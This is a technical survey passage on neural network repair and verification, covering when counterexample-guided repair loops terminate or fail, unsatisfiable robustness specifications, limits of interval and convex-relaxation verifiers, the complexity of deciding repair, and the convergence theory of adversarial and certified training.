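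The proof shows only that a suitable list exists. The loop finds one if the input set is also closed and bounded, the verifier is optimal, and the retraining solver either finds weights that satisfy all the stored constraints or proves that none exist. If the loop ran forever, the convergence argument for the exchange method would give limit weights that satisfy the specification, but by assumption no such weights exist. The solver must therefore report failure after finitely many rounds.

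The packing bound also limits the number of rounds. Let η be the smallest worst-case violation over all allowed weights, which is greater than zero. Every candidate violates the specification by at least η, so the bound applies with η in place of the tolerance. In the first example, the best weight is 10, which gives η = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With weights between −10 and 10, the bound gives at most 23 counterexamples, and the loop needed two.

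With an early-exit verifier, repair may never detect that the specification is unsatisfiable. In the first example, the verifier might return the counterexamples 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and so on, approaching 0.2. The weight then approaches 5, and the solver can always satisfy the constraints it has been given. Retraining with a margin ends this run too, but the solver's failure then proves only that no allowed weights satisfy the specification by that margin.

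### Why gradient training cannot give the proof

When gradient training stops at a positive loss, either no weights satisfy the specification or training has failed to find weights that do. Both can happen with the network y = ReLU(vx), the rule y ≥ 1 and the penalty max(0, 1 − y). At x = 0, the output is zero for every v, so no v satisfies the rule, and the penalty is always 1 with zero gradient. At x = 1 with v = −1, the penalty and gradient are the same, but v = 1 would satisfy the rule. The penalty and its gradient are therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases.

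Repeated failures from random starting weights are some evidence, though not proof, that no network of the given shape can satisfy a specification. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested three sizes of barrier network on three systems. For each combination, they tried four settings for how finely the method encloses the boundary B = 0, with ten random starts per setting. The table gives the range of success rates across the four settings.

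| System | One linear layer | Two linear layers | Three linear layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo (4D), linear | 100% | 40–90% | 30–50% |
| Lyapunov, polynomial | 20–60% | 0–100% | 0–80% |
| Exponential, neither linear nor polynomial | 0% | 0–60% | 0–90% |

The smallest network has no activation function, so in two dimensions its boundary is a straight line. It failed in all 40 runs on the Exponential system, and Kranzlmüller and colleagues conclude that it is not expressive enough. That is plausible, but the failures don't prove it, because each run stopped after 10,000 passes through the training data. On the Lyapunov system, the same network failed in more than half of the runs even though suitable weights exist.

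Other failures in the table have another cause. A larger network can closely approximate a straight boundary, yet the larger networks did worse on the linear system. On the Exponential system, the larger networks failed in every run with two of the settings and often succeeded with the other two, which used more splits or more refinement steps. These failures probably happened because the bounds were too loose, not because the networks were too small.

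### Contradictory properties and networks that are too small

If two properties require different labels for the same input, no function satisfies both, so a larger network doesn't help. Robustness rules can easily conflict in this way. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) defines ρ as the radius within which a label must stay the same, divided by half the distance between the closest two data points with different labels. If ρ is greater than 1, the regions around those two points overlap and the rules conflict. If ρ equals 1, the regions only touch, but a continuous function still can't have a different fixed value on each.

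When ρ is less than 1, a large enough network always exists, but a given network may be too small. Kim and colleagues prove that for some datasets of N points with d input numbers each, the first hidden layer needs at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d) neurons. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels and ρ = 0.5, this is 196 neurons and about 154,000 weights in the first layer alone. That result is for Euclidean distance. If the specification instead limits the change in each pixel, as most image specifications do, the requirement rises to 784 neurons for any ρ between 0.5 and 1. These are worst cases, and real images may need fewer neurons.

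Correcting a finite list of counterexamples is much easier than satisfying the full specification. A network with one hidden layer can fit any data exactly if it has more hidden neurons than data points and no two points contradict each other, as Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) recall in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*. A wide network can therefore pass many rounds of retraining before a failure on the stored inputs shows that the full specification is impossible.

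### Conflicts with accuracy

A network that gives the same output everywhere satisfies any robustness rule, so a conflict often appears only when the network must also fit its data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured this conflict using the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. They proved that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy data points in d dimensions more closely than the noise level, then with high probability L is at least of the order of

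√(nd/p).

Fitting n points usually takes about n parameters. Keeping L at a small constant takes about nd, which is d times as many.

The proof counts functions. In high dimensions, a function with a small L has almost the same value at most random inputs, so it is unlikely to match random labels. The probability that one fixed function matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). Up to rounding, a model with p bounded parameters can represent only about e^p different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. One of them is likely to match all n labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

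Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with earlier experiments on handwritten digits, in which robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. They use the formula to estimate that this task needs one to ten million parameters if the images effectively have 15 to 150 dimensions. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion. They call these estimates highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the effective dimension of real images.

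The law also depends on isoperimetry, the assumption that functions with a small L stay close to their average on most inputs. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that this assumption gives a stronger bound than the standard one only while L is below about √d. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that without it, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. The law is therefore a reason for caution about small networks, but it does not prove that any particular repair is impossible.

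If J must not exceed a fixed limit, an exact repair loop can detect a conflict with accuracy and stop as soon as the minimum of J under the stored constraints exceeds that limit. In the two-input network at the start, where J rose from 0 to 4 to 8, a loop with a limit of 5 would stop after the second counterexample because no acceptable repair exists.

### Correct networks that a verifier can never prove

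The loop can also fail because no network of the required shape both satisfies the specification and passes the chosen verifier. In the interval-arithmetic stall, changing the weights made the proof succeed. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) presents a case in which no choice of weights or architecture allows the proof to succeed.

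Mirman and colleagues consider a dataset of three numbers, −2, 0 and 2. For every radius r below 1, the network's output must be positive within r of 0 and negative within r of −2 and 2. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes 1 − |x|, satisfies this. Its true minimum on the interval from −r to r is 1 − r, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only 1 − 2r, so it can't prove that the output is positive when r is 0.5 or more. They proved that for every ReLU network, there is some radius below 1 at which interval arithmetic can't prove that the network meets the requirement.

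For any single radius below 1, however, a suitable network exists. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, cite a 2020 theorem that, for any continuous function and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds accurate to within that error. The network may need several layers. Mirman and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer, however wide, cannot pass interval analysis with radius 0.5 on nine or more points that are spaced 2 apart and alternate between the labels 1 and −1.

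The impossibility proofs assume exact real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a positive result for networks that compute with rounded numbers.

Tighter bounds remove some of these limits but not all. Baader and colleagues showed that the triangle relaxation, the tightest method that bounds each neuron separately with linear inequalities, can be exact for convex piecewise linear functions of one input, such as |x|. But for every finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y, the method's bounds are inexact on at least one box.

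Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that a convex relaxation can still give inexact bounds when it bounds all neurons of a layer together. In their example, the first layer can produce the hidden values (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the hidden values u₁ and u₂, and its true minimum is 1. Any convex set containing the possible hidden values must also contain the midpoint, where the result is zero, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most zero.

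A loop using this verifier would never accept the network for the rule y ≥ 0.5, although the network satisfies it easily. Mao and colleagues give two remedies. One divides the input set into smaller polytopes, as branch and bound does. The other adds a polynomial number of neurons that make the bounds exact without changing the network's function, but this cannot work for methods that bound neurons separately.

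### How hard it is to decide whether a repair exists

An exact retraining solver has to decide whether any weights satisfy a finite list of constraints. The closely related training problem is to decide whether any weights keep the total error on given data within a given limit. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that this problem is equivalent to solving polynomial systems in real numbers. Such problems form the class ∃ℝ, read "there exist reals". It contains all of NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most researchers expect it to be strictly larger.

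The result holds even for one hidden layer without activation functions, three outputs and an error limit of zero. The original proof relied on specially chosen connections between neurons, but Bertschinger and colleagues then proved the result for fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs. With a single output, the problem is in NP. Bertschinger and colleagues also found training problems with whole-number data that only irrational weights can solve. A solver restricted to rational weights would wrongly report that these problems have no solution.

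The repair problem is to decide whether weights exist such that the output is allowed for all inputs. This pattern of "exists" followed by "for all" defines the complexity class ∃∀ℝ, one level above ∃ℝ. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* places repair in this class when the weights are real numbers, even if only a limited number of them may change. If the weights must come from a finite grid, repair belongs to the lower class Σ₂ᴾ, because an algorithm can guess the weights and then check them with one call to a verifier. The paper conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in each class, but this is unproved.

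When weights and inputs are bounded, finitely many inputs are enough to prove that no network of the given shape satisfies the specification, but deciding whether one does is probably still hard. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Schaefer and Štefankovič, 2022) shows that the hardest problems in classes such as ∃∀ℝ remain so when the variables have bounded ranges. Activation functions such as the sigmoid can make the problem harder. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) proves that training with such a function is as hard as solving systems that include it, and *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that such problems might not be decidable.

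These are worst-case results for exact answers. Abrahamsen and colleagues leave open whether finding nearly optimal weights is equally hard. Gradient training often finds good weights in practice, but it cannot prove that no weights satisfy a specification, because such a proof must rule out every choice of weights.

### What to do when the specification is impossible

Impossibility is easier to prove when the repair is restricted. If repair changes only one layer and keeps the linear pieces in place, a short certificate can prove that the resulting linear program has no solution. For example, with the three samples that ruled out the barrier function wx − b, adding the inequalities at 2 and −2 gives b < 0, but the one at 0 requires b ≥ 0. Anyone can check this without trusting the solver. Exact solving also identified the database regression models that Boetius and colleagues could not repair.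 Such a certificate covers only the chosen layer or model, so a wider repair may still work.

Another response is to penalize violations instead of forbidding them, as in the min-max form of the repair problem. For stored counterexamples, this means adding a variable s ≥ 0 for the allowed violation:

minimize s over all allowed weights, subject to f_Sat(net_θ(x⁽ⁱ⁾)) ≥ −s for every stored counterexample.

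This problem always has a solution when the weights are bounded. Unlike SpecRepair's penalties, its minimum gives a lower bound on the worst violation of any network. An optimal verifier finds the current network's worst violation, which is an upper bound. In the example with g = 0.01 and w ≤ 10, storing x = 0.01 gives w = 10 and s = 0.9. The verifier also finds a worst violation of 0.9, so no allowed weight does better. A positive lower bound proves that the original rule is impossible to satisfy, but only if the solver finds the true minimum.

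A larger network helps if the properties do not contradict each other. Replacing w·ReLU(x) with w·ReLU(vx) gives 100x when both weights are 10, which is just enough at x = 0.01. But the proof that the loop must stop requires a single bounded set of weights, so it applies if the network's size has a fixed limit, but not if the network can keep growing.

The remaining choice is to weaken the specification, using the value of s to decide by how much. With s = 0.9, the example can satisfy y ≥ 0.1 on the whole interval, or y ≥ 1 if the interval starts at 0.1. For image classifiers, the usual change is a smaller radius ρ. Kim and colleagues prove that robustness at a sufficiently small radius requires no more parameters than fitting the data points alone, apart from logarithmic factors. But for 60,000 images of 784 pixels, their theorem guarantees this only when ρ is at most about one eight-millionth,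 which is far too small to be useful. At larger radii, robustness may require extra parameters, and the designer has to choose between a bigger network and a weaker guarantee.

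## Adversarial training: convergence without a verifier

Adversarial training is a repair loop that needs less computation because it replaces the verifier with a gradient attack and full retraining with a single gradient step on the weights. Several theorems show that this loop converges, but most bound the loss only against the attack used in training, and the strongest require networks far wider than any in use.

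### The loop with a gradient attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

minimize over θ the average over training examples (x, y) of max over z in S of L(θ, x + z, y).

Here L is the training loss, y is the correct label and S is the set of allowed perturbations z, usually all changes of at most r per pixel. The min-max form of the repair problem had a single maximum over all inputs, whereas this objective averages a separate maximum for each training image. The average can therefore be low while the network still mislabels some perturbed images.

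Each round has four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random perturbation to each.
2. Change every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the result so that no pixel differs from the original by more than r. Repeat this several times. This attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD).
3. Take one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.
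4. Discard the perturbed images and start again with the next batch.

Adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD) as a falsifier, which can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. The training loop also discards its counterexamples after using them, which was enough to make even a linear model cycle. Training normally ends after a fixed number of passes through the data, whether or not counterexamples remain.

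The first results were still a large improvement. In 2017, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labeled 95.2% of unmodified test images correctly, but only 3.5% after a 20-step PGD attack with changes of up to 8/255. Adversarial training with a seven-step attack raised accuracy under the 20-step attack to 45.8% and lowered accuracy on unmodified images to 87.3%.

The robustness a network gains depends heavily on the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues also trained the network against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step instead of several small ones. The network reached 95.1% accuracy against FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on unmodified images, but 0.0% against PGD. Training had converged against FGSM without protecting the network from a stronger attack.

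PGD might also miss perturbations with much higher loss. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not find much higher losses, although isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

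### Danskin's theorem

The third step treats the perturbed images as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s explains when this is legitimate. Let g(θ, z) be the loss on one image with perturbation z, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over S. The theorem assumes that S is compact, that g is continuous and differentiable in θ, and that its gradient in θ is continuous in both θ and z. The slope of φ in any direction h is then

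φ′(θ; h) = max over all worst perturbations z of h · ∇g(θ, z),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If there is only one worst perturbation z*, φ is differentiable and its gradient is simply ∇g(θ, z*). The movement of the worst perturbation has no first-order effect, so training can ignore it.

Adversarial training meets neither of the main conditions exactly, because ReLU networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues argued that training almost never lands exactly on a kink, and that a gradient step computed at a local maximum at least lowers the loss near that perturbation. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

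### When several inputs are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary that if z* is any worst perturbation and the gradient there is not zero, a small step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false, because the step can raise φ no matter how small it is.

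An example from Cevher's *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* shows the error. Here φ(θ) is the maximum of θz over z in [−1, 1], which is |θ|. At θ = 0, every z is a worst perturbation, and z = 1 gives the gradient 1. The published proof shows that φ rises in the direction of the gradient and concludes that it falls in the opposite direction, but |θ| rises in both directions from zero.

In that example θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no step could have helped. Two weights are enough to produce the error away from the minimum:

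g(θ, z) = θ₁² + 4zθ₂, with z in [−1, 1], so φ(θ) = θ₁² + 4|θ₂|.

At θ = (1, 0) all perturbations tie, and φ is 1. If the attack returns z = 1, the gradient is (2, 4), and a step of size s against it gives φ = 1 + 12s + 4s², which is more than 1 for every positive s. If training averages the gradients at z = 1 and z = −1, the average is (2, 0), and a small step against it lowers φ.

Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction. Correcting one adversarial example can make the network more vulnerable to another, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, so the method collects several for each image and computes the best weighted average of their gradients. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training and was more stable than with PGD. But PGD did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalization,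 which rescales values within each batch, and Latorre and colleagues note that current theory cannot explain this.

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause similar trouble because real training steps have finite size. Suppose the example starts at (1, 0.01), where z = 1 is the only worst perturbation, with step size s = 0.1. The first step moves θ₂ to −0.39 and raises φ from 1.04 to 2.20. The worst perturbation is now z = −1, and the next step moves θ₂ back to 0.01. As θ₁ shrinks to zero, θ₂ alternates between these two values forever, even though the attack is exact in every round, and φ ends up alternating between 0.04 and 1.56. Smaller steps reduce the swings, and with s = 0.001, φ settles at about 0.008.

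For convex losses, steps that shrink at a suitable rate remove the swings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the weights. It implies that the gradient at any worst perturbation is a subgradient of φ. A small enough step against a subgradient moves the weights closer to the best ones, even if φ rises. In the example, the step from (1, 0) reduces the distance to the solution (0, 0) whenever s is below 0.2. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so this argument does not apply directly.

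### When the attack misses the worst input

A weak attack can also stop training altogether. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient at a perturbation other than the worst one may be zero, which leaves the weights unchanged. For example, let the loss be ReLU(θz) with θ = 1 and z in [−1, 1]. The worst loss is 1, at z = 1. If the attack starts at z = −0.5, the loss and its gradients with respect to z and θ are all zero, so neither z nor θ changes. A random start avoids this half the time, which is one reason to draw new starting points in every round.

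An attack that finds the exact maximum of the loss can still miss a counterexample. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives an example with four labels, of which "dog" is correct. One perturbation results in a probability of 0.49 for "dog" and 0.51 for "cat", so the network is wrong. Another results in 0.26 for "dog" and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for the other labels, so the network is still right. The usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, is 0.71 for the first perturbation and 1.35 for the second, so an attack that maximizes it selects the harmless one. The paper therefore has the attack maximize the amount by which a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's. This amount works as a satisfaction function with its sign reversed.

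### Spirals in a two-player game

A different failure occurs when the attack and the weights change at the same time. The standard example is the game

min over x, max over y of xy,

where x stands for the weights and y for the perturbation. The solution is (0, 0). Gradient descent-ascent updates both numbers at once:

x ← x − ηy, y ← y + ηx.

The new squared distance from the solution is (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Every step therefore moves the pair further away, whatever the step size η. With η = 0.1, the pair circles the solution about once every 63 steps, and the distance doubles after 140 steps.

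Limiting y to [−1, 1], as adversarial training limits perturbations, stops the growth but not the circling. With η = 0.1, x keeps swinging between about −1.1 and 1.1. If the attack instead finds the best y before each update of x, the gradient for x is 1 when x is positive and −1 when it is negative, so x moves straight towards zero and then stays within 0.1 of it.

Adversarial training would behave like the first version if it kept each image's perturbation between weight updates and changed it by only one small step. Standard adversarial training restarts the attack and runs it for several steps before each update, so it is closer to the second version. Solving the inner problem accurately prevents cycles caused by an attack that lags behind the weights, but preventing the alternation between tied perturbations requires smaller steps or averaged gradients.

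In some applications, the inner problem cannot be solved accurately. Cevher mentions generative adversarial networks, in which a second network judges the output of the first, so solving the inner problem means training a network. The extragradient method helps in such cases. It takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original point. In the game xy, each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 for any step size η below 1, so the pair spirals inward.

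No such remedy works for every game. Cevher describes small examples in which common training methods settle into a loop that contains no solution. He also cites a result that finding even an approximate local solution of a smooth min-max problem is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium and probably has no fast algorithm.

### Convergence to a stationary point

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proved convergence for inexact attacks by measuring how far each attack is from finished. For an image x⁰ and a perturbed version x, their measure is

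c(x) = r‖∇ₓL‖₁ − (x − x⁰) · ∇ₓL,

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss at x with respect to the pixels and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. This is how much the loss could still rise within the allowed box if it were linear. Take two pixels, r = 0.1 and a constant gradient of (3, −1). At the original image, c is 0.4. After a change of (0.1, 0) it is 0.1, and after (0.1, −0.1) it is zero.

The theorem has three assumptions:

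- The gradients of the loss change at a limited rate when the weights or the pixels change.
- The loss is strongly concave in the pixels around each training image. It then has a single peak there and curves downwards from it at a rate of at least μ.
- The variance of the gradient estimates from batches is at most σ².

If every attack reaches c ≤ τ, then over T updates with a suitable step size,

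average of E‖∇φ(θₜ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2K²τ/μ.

Here φ is the true worst-case loss averaged over the training images, and Δ is the difference between its starting value and its minimum. K limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the pixels, and L is a constant computed from all the rates of change. The first term shrinks as training continues, tenfold for every hundredfold increase in T. The second term comes from strong concavity, which ensures that an input with c ≤ τ lies within √(τ/μ) of the worst one, and it shrinks only if the attack improves.

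In adversarial training, the gradient of the worst-case loss converges to zero, but the loss itself may not. The weights approach a stationary point, where the network may still be bad. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could converge to giving every image the same label.

Strong concavity also fails for every ReLU network with the cross-entropy loss, because the network's scores are linear in the pixels on each linear piece, and the cross-entropy of linear scores is convex. Without concavity, c can be 0 even when the attack has not found the worst input. In the ReLU(θz) example, c is 0 at z = −0.5, where the loss is 0, but the worst loss is 1.

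The measure was still useful in experiments. Wang and colleagues found that attacks with a low c mattered late in training but could do harm early, so they started with weak attacks and gradually required a lower c. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, accuracy against 20-step PGD rose from 45.8% to 48.7%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 87.3% to 85.0%. The theorem does not predict that starting with weak attacks would help, since its bound improves only when the attacks get stronger.

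### Very wide networks

Other theorems show that the loss itself becomes small if the network is wide enough. When a layer has very many neurons, each weight has to move only slightly to change the output. Few neurons then switch on or off at any given input, so the output is almost a linear function of the weights. This makes training nearly convex, so results from online learning apply, and these hold for any sequence of inputs that an attack might produce. Last-layer repair achieves the same linearity by freezing the hidden layers.

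Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that adversarial training converges for ReLU networks with H layers and d inputs. After each step, their method moves the weights back into a small region, its size set by R, around their random starting values. Within about R²H²/ε² steps, the loss against the training attack comes at least once within ε of the lowest true worst-case loss in that region. Each layer's width must be at least on the order of both R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ and d². For R = 1, H = 2 and ε = 0.1, the first expression is about 650 billion neurons per layer, before any constant factor.

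The theorem holds for any attack, even one that returns every image unchanged. In that case it bounds only the ordinary training loss and guarantees no robustness. If the attack always finds the worst input, the bound covers the true worst case. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to attacks stronger than the one used in training.

A second question is whether the region contains a robust network. Gao and colleagues showed that it does for networks with one hidden layer if R is large enough, but the width they need can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) reduced the required width to a polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained without the step that moves the weights back. They scale all images to length 1 and assume that any two are at least D apart, where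 D is more than twice the perturbation radius ρ. The required width is then polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ), where n is the number of training images and γ = D(D − 2ρ).

The exponent 1/γ makes the result sensitive to the closest pair of images. For n = 50,000, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, images spread out like random points have D ≈ 1.22, and (n/ε)^(1/γ) is about 14,000. If two images are 0.2 apart, the same expression is about 10²⁸⁵. Zhang and colleagues found that only a very small fraction of CIFAR-10 images are this close to another, and they suggest leaving these images out and accepting errors on them.

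### Training on interval bounds

Certified training replaces the attack with a bound, so it doesn't depend on the attack's quality. In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) analyzed certified training with simple interval bounds.

They proved that, with high probability, training reaches a point where the bounds prove the network robust on every training image. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, training changes only that layer, and the steps are infinitely small. The radius r must be at most of the order of

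p²λ²/(d^2.5 n³),

where p is the allowed probability of failure and λ measures how differently the training images affect the weights. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels and pλ = 1, this is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, while typical image specifications allow changes of 8/255, or about 0.03. The width must be at least about 10²⁶ neurons, again ignoring constants.

In this kind of analysis, ordinary training always converges if the network is wide enough. For interval bounds, the proof fails when r is above the limit, however wide the network is. Wang and colleagues think this may reflect a limitation of the method, though a better proof might allow a larger radius.

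### Is there a round in which the specification holds?

With a gradient attack, none of these theorems gives a round in which the specification holds, even for the training images alone.

| Theorem | What it bounds | Gives a point at which every training image is robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2019) | Gradient of the true worst-case loss, averaged over rounds | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Lowest loss against the training attack in any round | Only if the attack is exact |
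| Zhang and colleagues | Lowest loss against the training attack in any round | Only if the attack is exact |
| Wang and colleagues (2022) | Upper bound on the true worst-case loss | Yes, for a tiny radius |

The two conditional entries follow from a calculation. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1 and the loss is the distance between the output and the label. If the average loss over n images is below 1/n, no loss can reach 1, so every output has the correct sign. For 50,000 images, this requires ε below 0.00002. However, an exact attack is an optimal verifier, so a loop that uses one to meet this condition does have a verifier.

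## Online learning: counting the counterexamples a learner can need

Online learning studies learners that make a series of decisions and see the loss from each one only afterwards. Its theorems bound the number of counterexamples a repair loop can need, and some of these bounds do not grow with the number of weights. The bounds apply directly when the violation is a convex function of the weights, as in last-layer repair with a linear rule. For whole networks, the guarantees are weaker or require a learner that no computer could run.

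### Repair as a repeated game

In round t, the learner proposes weights θₜ and the verifier answers with an input xₜ. Write v(θ, x) = −f_Sat(net_θ(x)) for the violation, which is positive when the output is not allowed. The learner's cost in the round is v(θₜ, xₜ). Its regret after T rounds is the difference between its total cost and that of the best fixed weights in hindsight:

R_T = Σ v(θₜ, xₜ) − min over θ of Σ v(θ, xₜ).

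Suppose that the average regret R_T/T is at most ε, the verifier is optimal, and some weights θ* satisfy the specification. A bound on every violation then follows in four steps:

1. The violation v(θ*, xₜ) is at most zero in every round, so the best fixed weights have a total cost of at most zero.
2. The learner's average cost is therefore at most ε.
3. Because the verifier is optimal, each cost is the worst violation of that round's weights. At any single input x, the average violation over the rounds is therefore also at most ε.
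4. If v is convex in the weights, the averaged weights violate the constraint at x by no more than this average.

The averaged weights therefore violate no constraint by more than ε. By Step 2, the same is true of the weights from at least one round, since the costs cannot all exceed their average.

Gradient descent is a learner with low regret. After each counterexample, it takes one step of size η against the gradient of v and, if necessary, moves the weights back into the allowed set. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2003 theorem by Zinkevich that limits the regret over T rounds to GD√T for convex costs, where G is the largest gradient length and D is the diameter of the allowed set. The average regret is therefore at most ε after G²D²/ε² rounds.

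The earlier example of a line that must have a height of at least 1 on [0, 1] shows how this differs from retraining. When the loop retrained on only the latest counterexample, the weights alternated between (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever. Gradient descent doesn't store counterexamples either, but it adds η(1 − x, x) to the current weights instead of computing new ones. With η = 0.1, a counterexample at x = 0 raises only the first weight, by 0.1, and one at x = 1 raises only the second, by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), the loop reaches (1, 1) after 20 corrections and stops. If both weights must lie between 0 and 2, then G = 1 and D² = 8, and the theorem's upper bound is 800 rounds for ε = 0.1.

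### Replacing the solver or the verifier

Ben-Tal and colleagues apply the gradient steps to the input instead of the weights. In each round, the input takes a small step in the direction that increases the violation, and a solver then finds weights that satisfy the constraints for that input alone, to within ε. After about G²D²/ε² solver calls, the average of these weights violates no constraint by more than 2ε, where G and D now refer to the inputs. If GD = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 10,000 calls.

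Each call solves a problem of the original size, whereas the exchange method's problem grows by one constraint per round. If the solver finds that the constraints for any one input have no solution, the specification cannot be satisfied. The theorem requires a violation that is convex in the weights and concave in the inputs. Linear models with a linear rule meet both conditions, but ReLU networks generally meet neither.

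Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan (2016), in *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization*, replace the solver with gradient steps too, and still need only on the order of 1/ε² rounds. They also analyze a version with an optimal verifier, where gradient steps update only the weights, as in the straight-line example. Their bound is almost independent of the number of weights, while the packing bound for the exchange method is exponential in it.

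This version can also prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy. If the average cost is above ε when the average regret is at most ε, every choice of weights has a positive total cost on the inputs seen, so none satisfies the specification. To minimize J as well, the method has to run repeatedly with different limits on J. In tests on investment portfolios, methods with full solvers were faster than gradient steps on small problems but slower on large ones.

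The order of 1/ε² has been hard to improve in general. Besancon and Kurtz (2024), in *A Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Oracle-Based Robust Optimization*, match it with a different method and describe it as the best known bound for their problem. Postek and Shtern (2021), in *First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation*, reach 1/ε when the constraints are linear in both the weights and the inputs, apart from constant terms. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, 1/ε² is a million rounds and 1/ε is a thousand.

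### A mixture of networks

For networks, Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, avoid the need for convexity by assuming a good training method. Suppose there are m constraints, each with a loss Lᵢ(θ) between 0 and 1. The trainer accepts any weighting of the losses and returns a network whose weighted loss is at most α times the lowest possible. The algorithm then works as follows:

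1. Give every constraint the same importance, pᵢ = 1/m.
2. Train a network θₜ to minimize the weighted loss Σ pᵢLᵢ(θ).
3. Multiply each pᵢ by exp(ηLᵢ(θₜ)), so that constraints with high losses gain importance, and rescale the pᵢ to add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T networks, and return all of them as a mixture.

Let τ be the lowest worst-case loss that any single network can achieve. With a suitable η, the mixture satisfies

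max over i of (1/T) Σ Lᵢ(θₜ) ≤ ατ + √(2 ln m / T).

The first term comes from the trainer, whose weighted loss never exceeds ατ. The second is the average regret of the importance weights. For 1,000 constraints, 1,382 trainings bring the second term down to 0.1, and a million constraints need only twice as many trainings. A grid with 1,000 values for each of the five ACAS Xu inputs has 10¹⁵ points and needs 6,908 trainings, but step 3 would have to update 10¹⁵ numbers after each one.

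The bound applies to a network drawn at random from the mixture, and every network in the mixture may still be faulty. Suppose there are two constraints, a loss above 0.5 means a wrong output, and the trainer can choose among three networks:

| Network | Loss on constraint 1 | Loss on constraint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Only C is correct on both constraints, but an exact trainer never returns it, because A or B has a weighted loss of at most 0.3 under any weighting, while C's is always 0.4. The algorithm alternates between A and B, and their mixture has an average loss of 0.3 on each constraint, below C's 0.4. However, any network drawn from the mixture gives a wrong output on one of the constraints.

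Averaging the networks' weights does not solve the problem, because the average of two networks that satisfy a rule can violate it. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, so it satisfies the rule y ≥ 1 at x = −1 and x = 1. Swapping its two hidden neurons gives a second network with the same outputs. Averaging their weights gives each hidden neuron an input weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network outputs zero everywhere.

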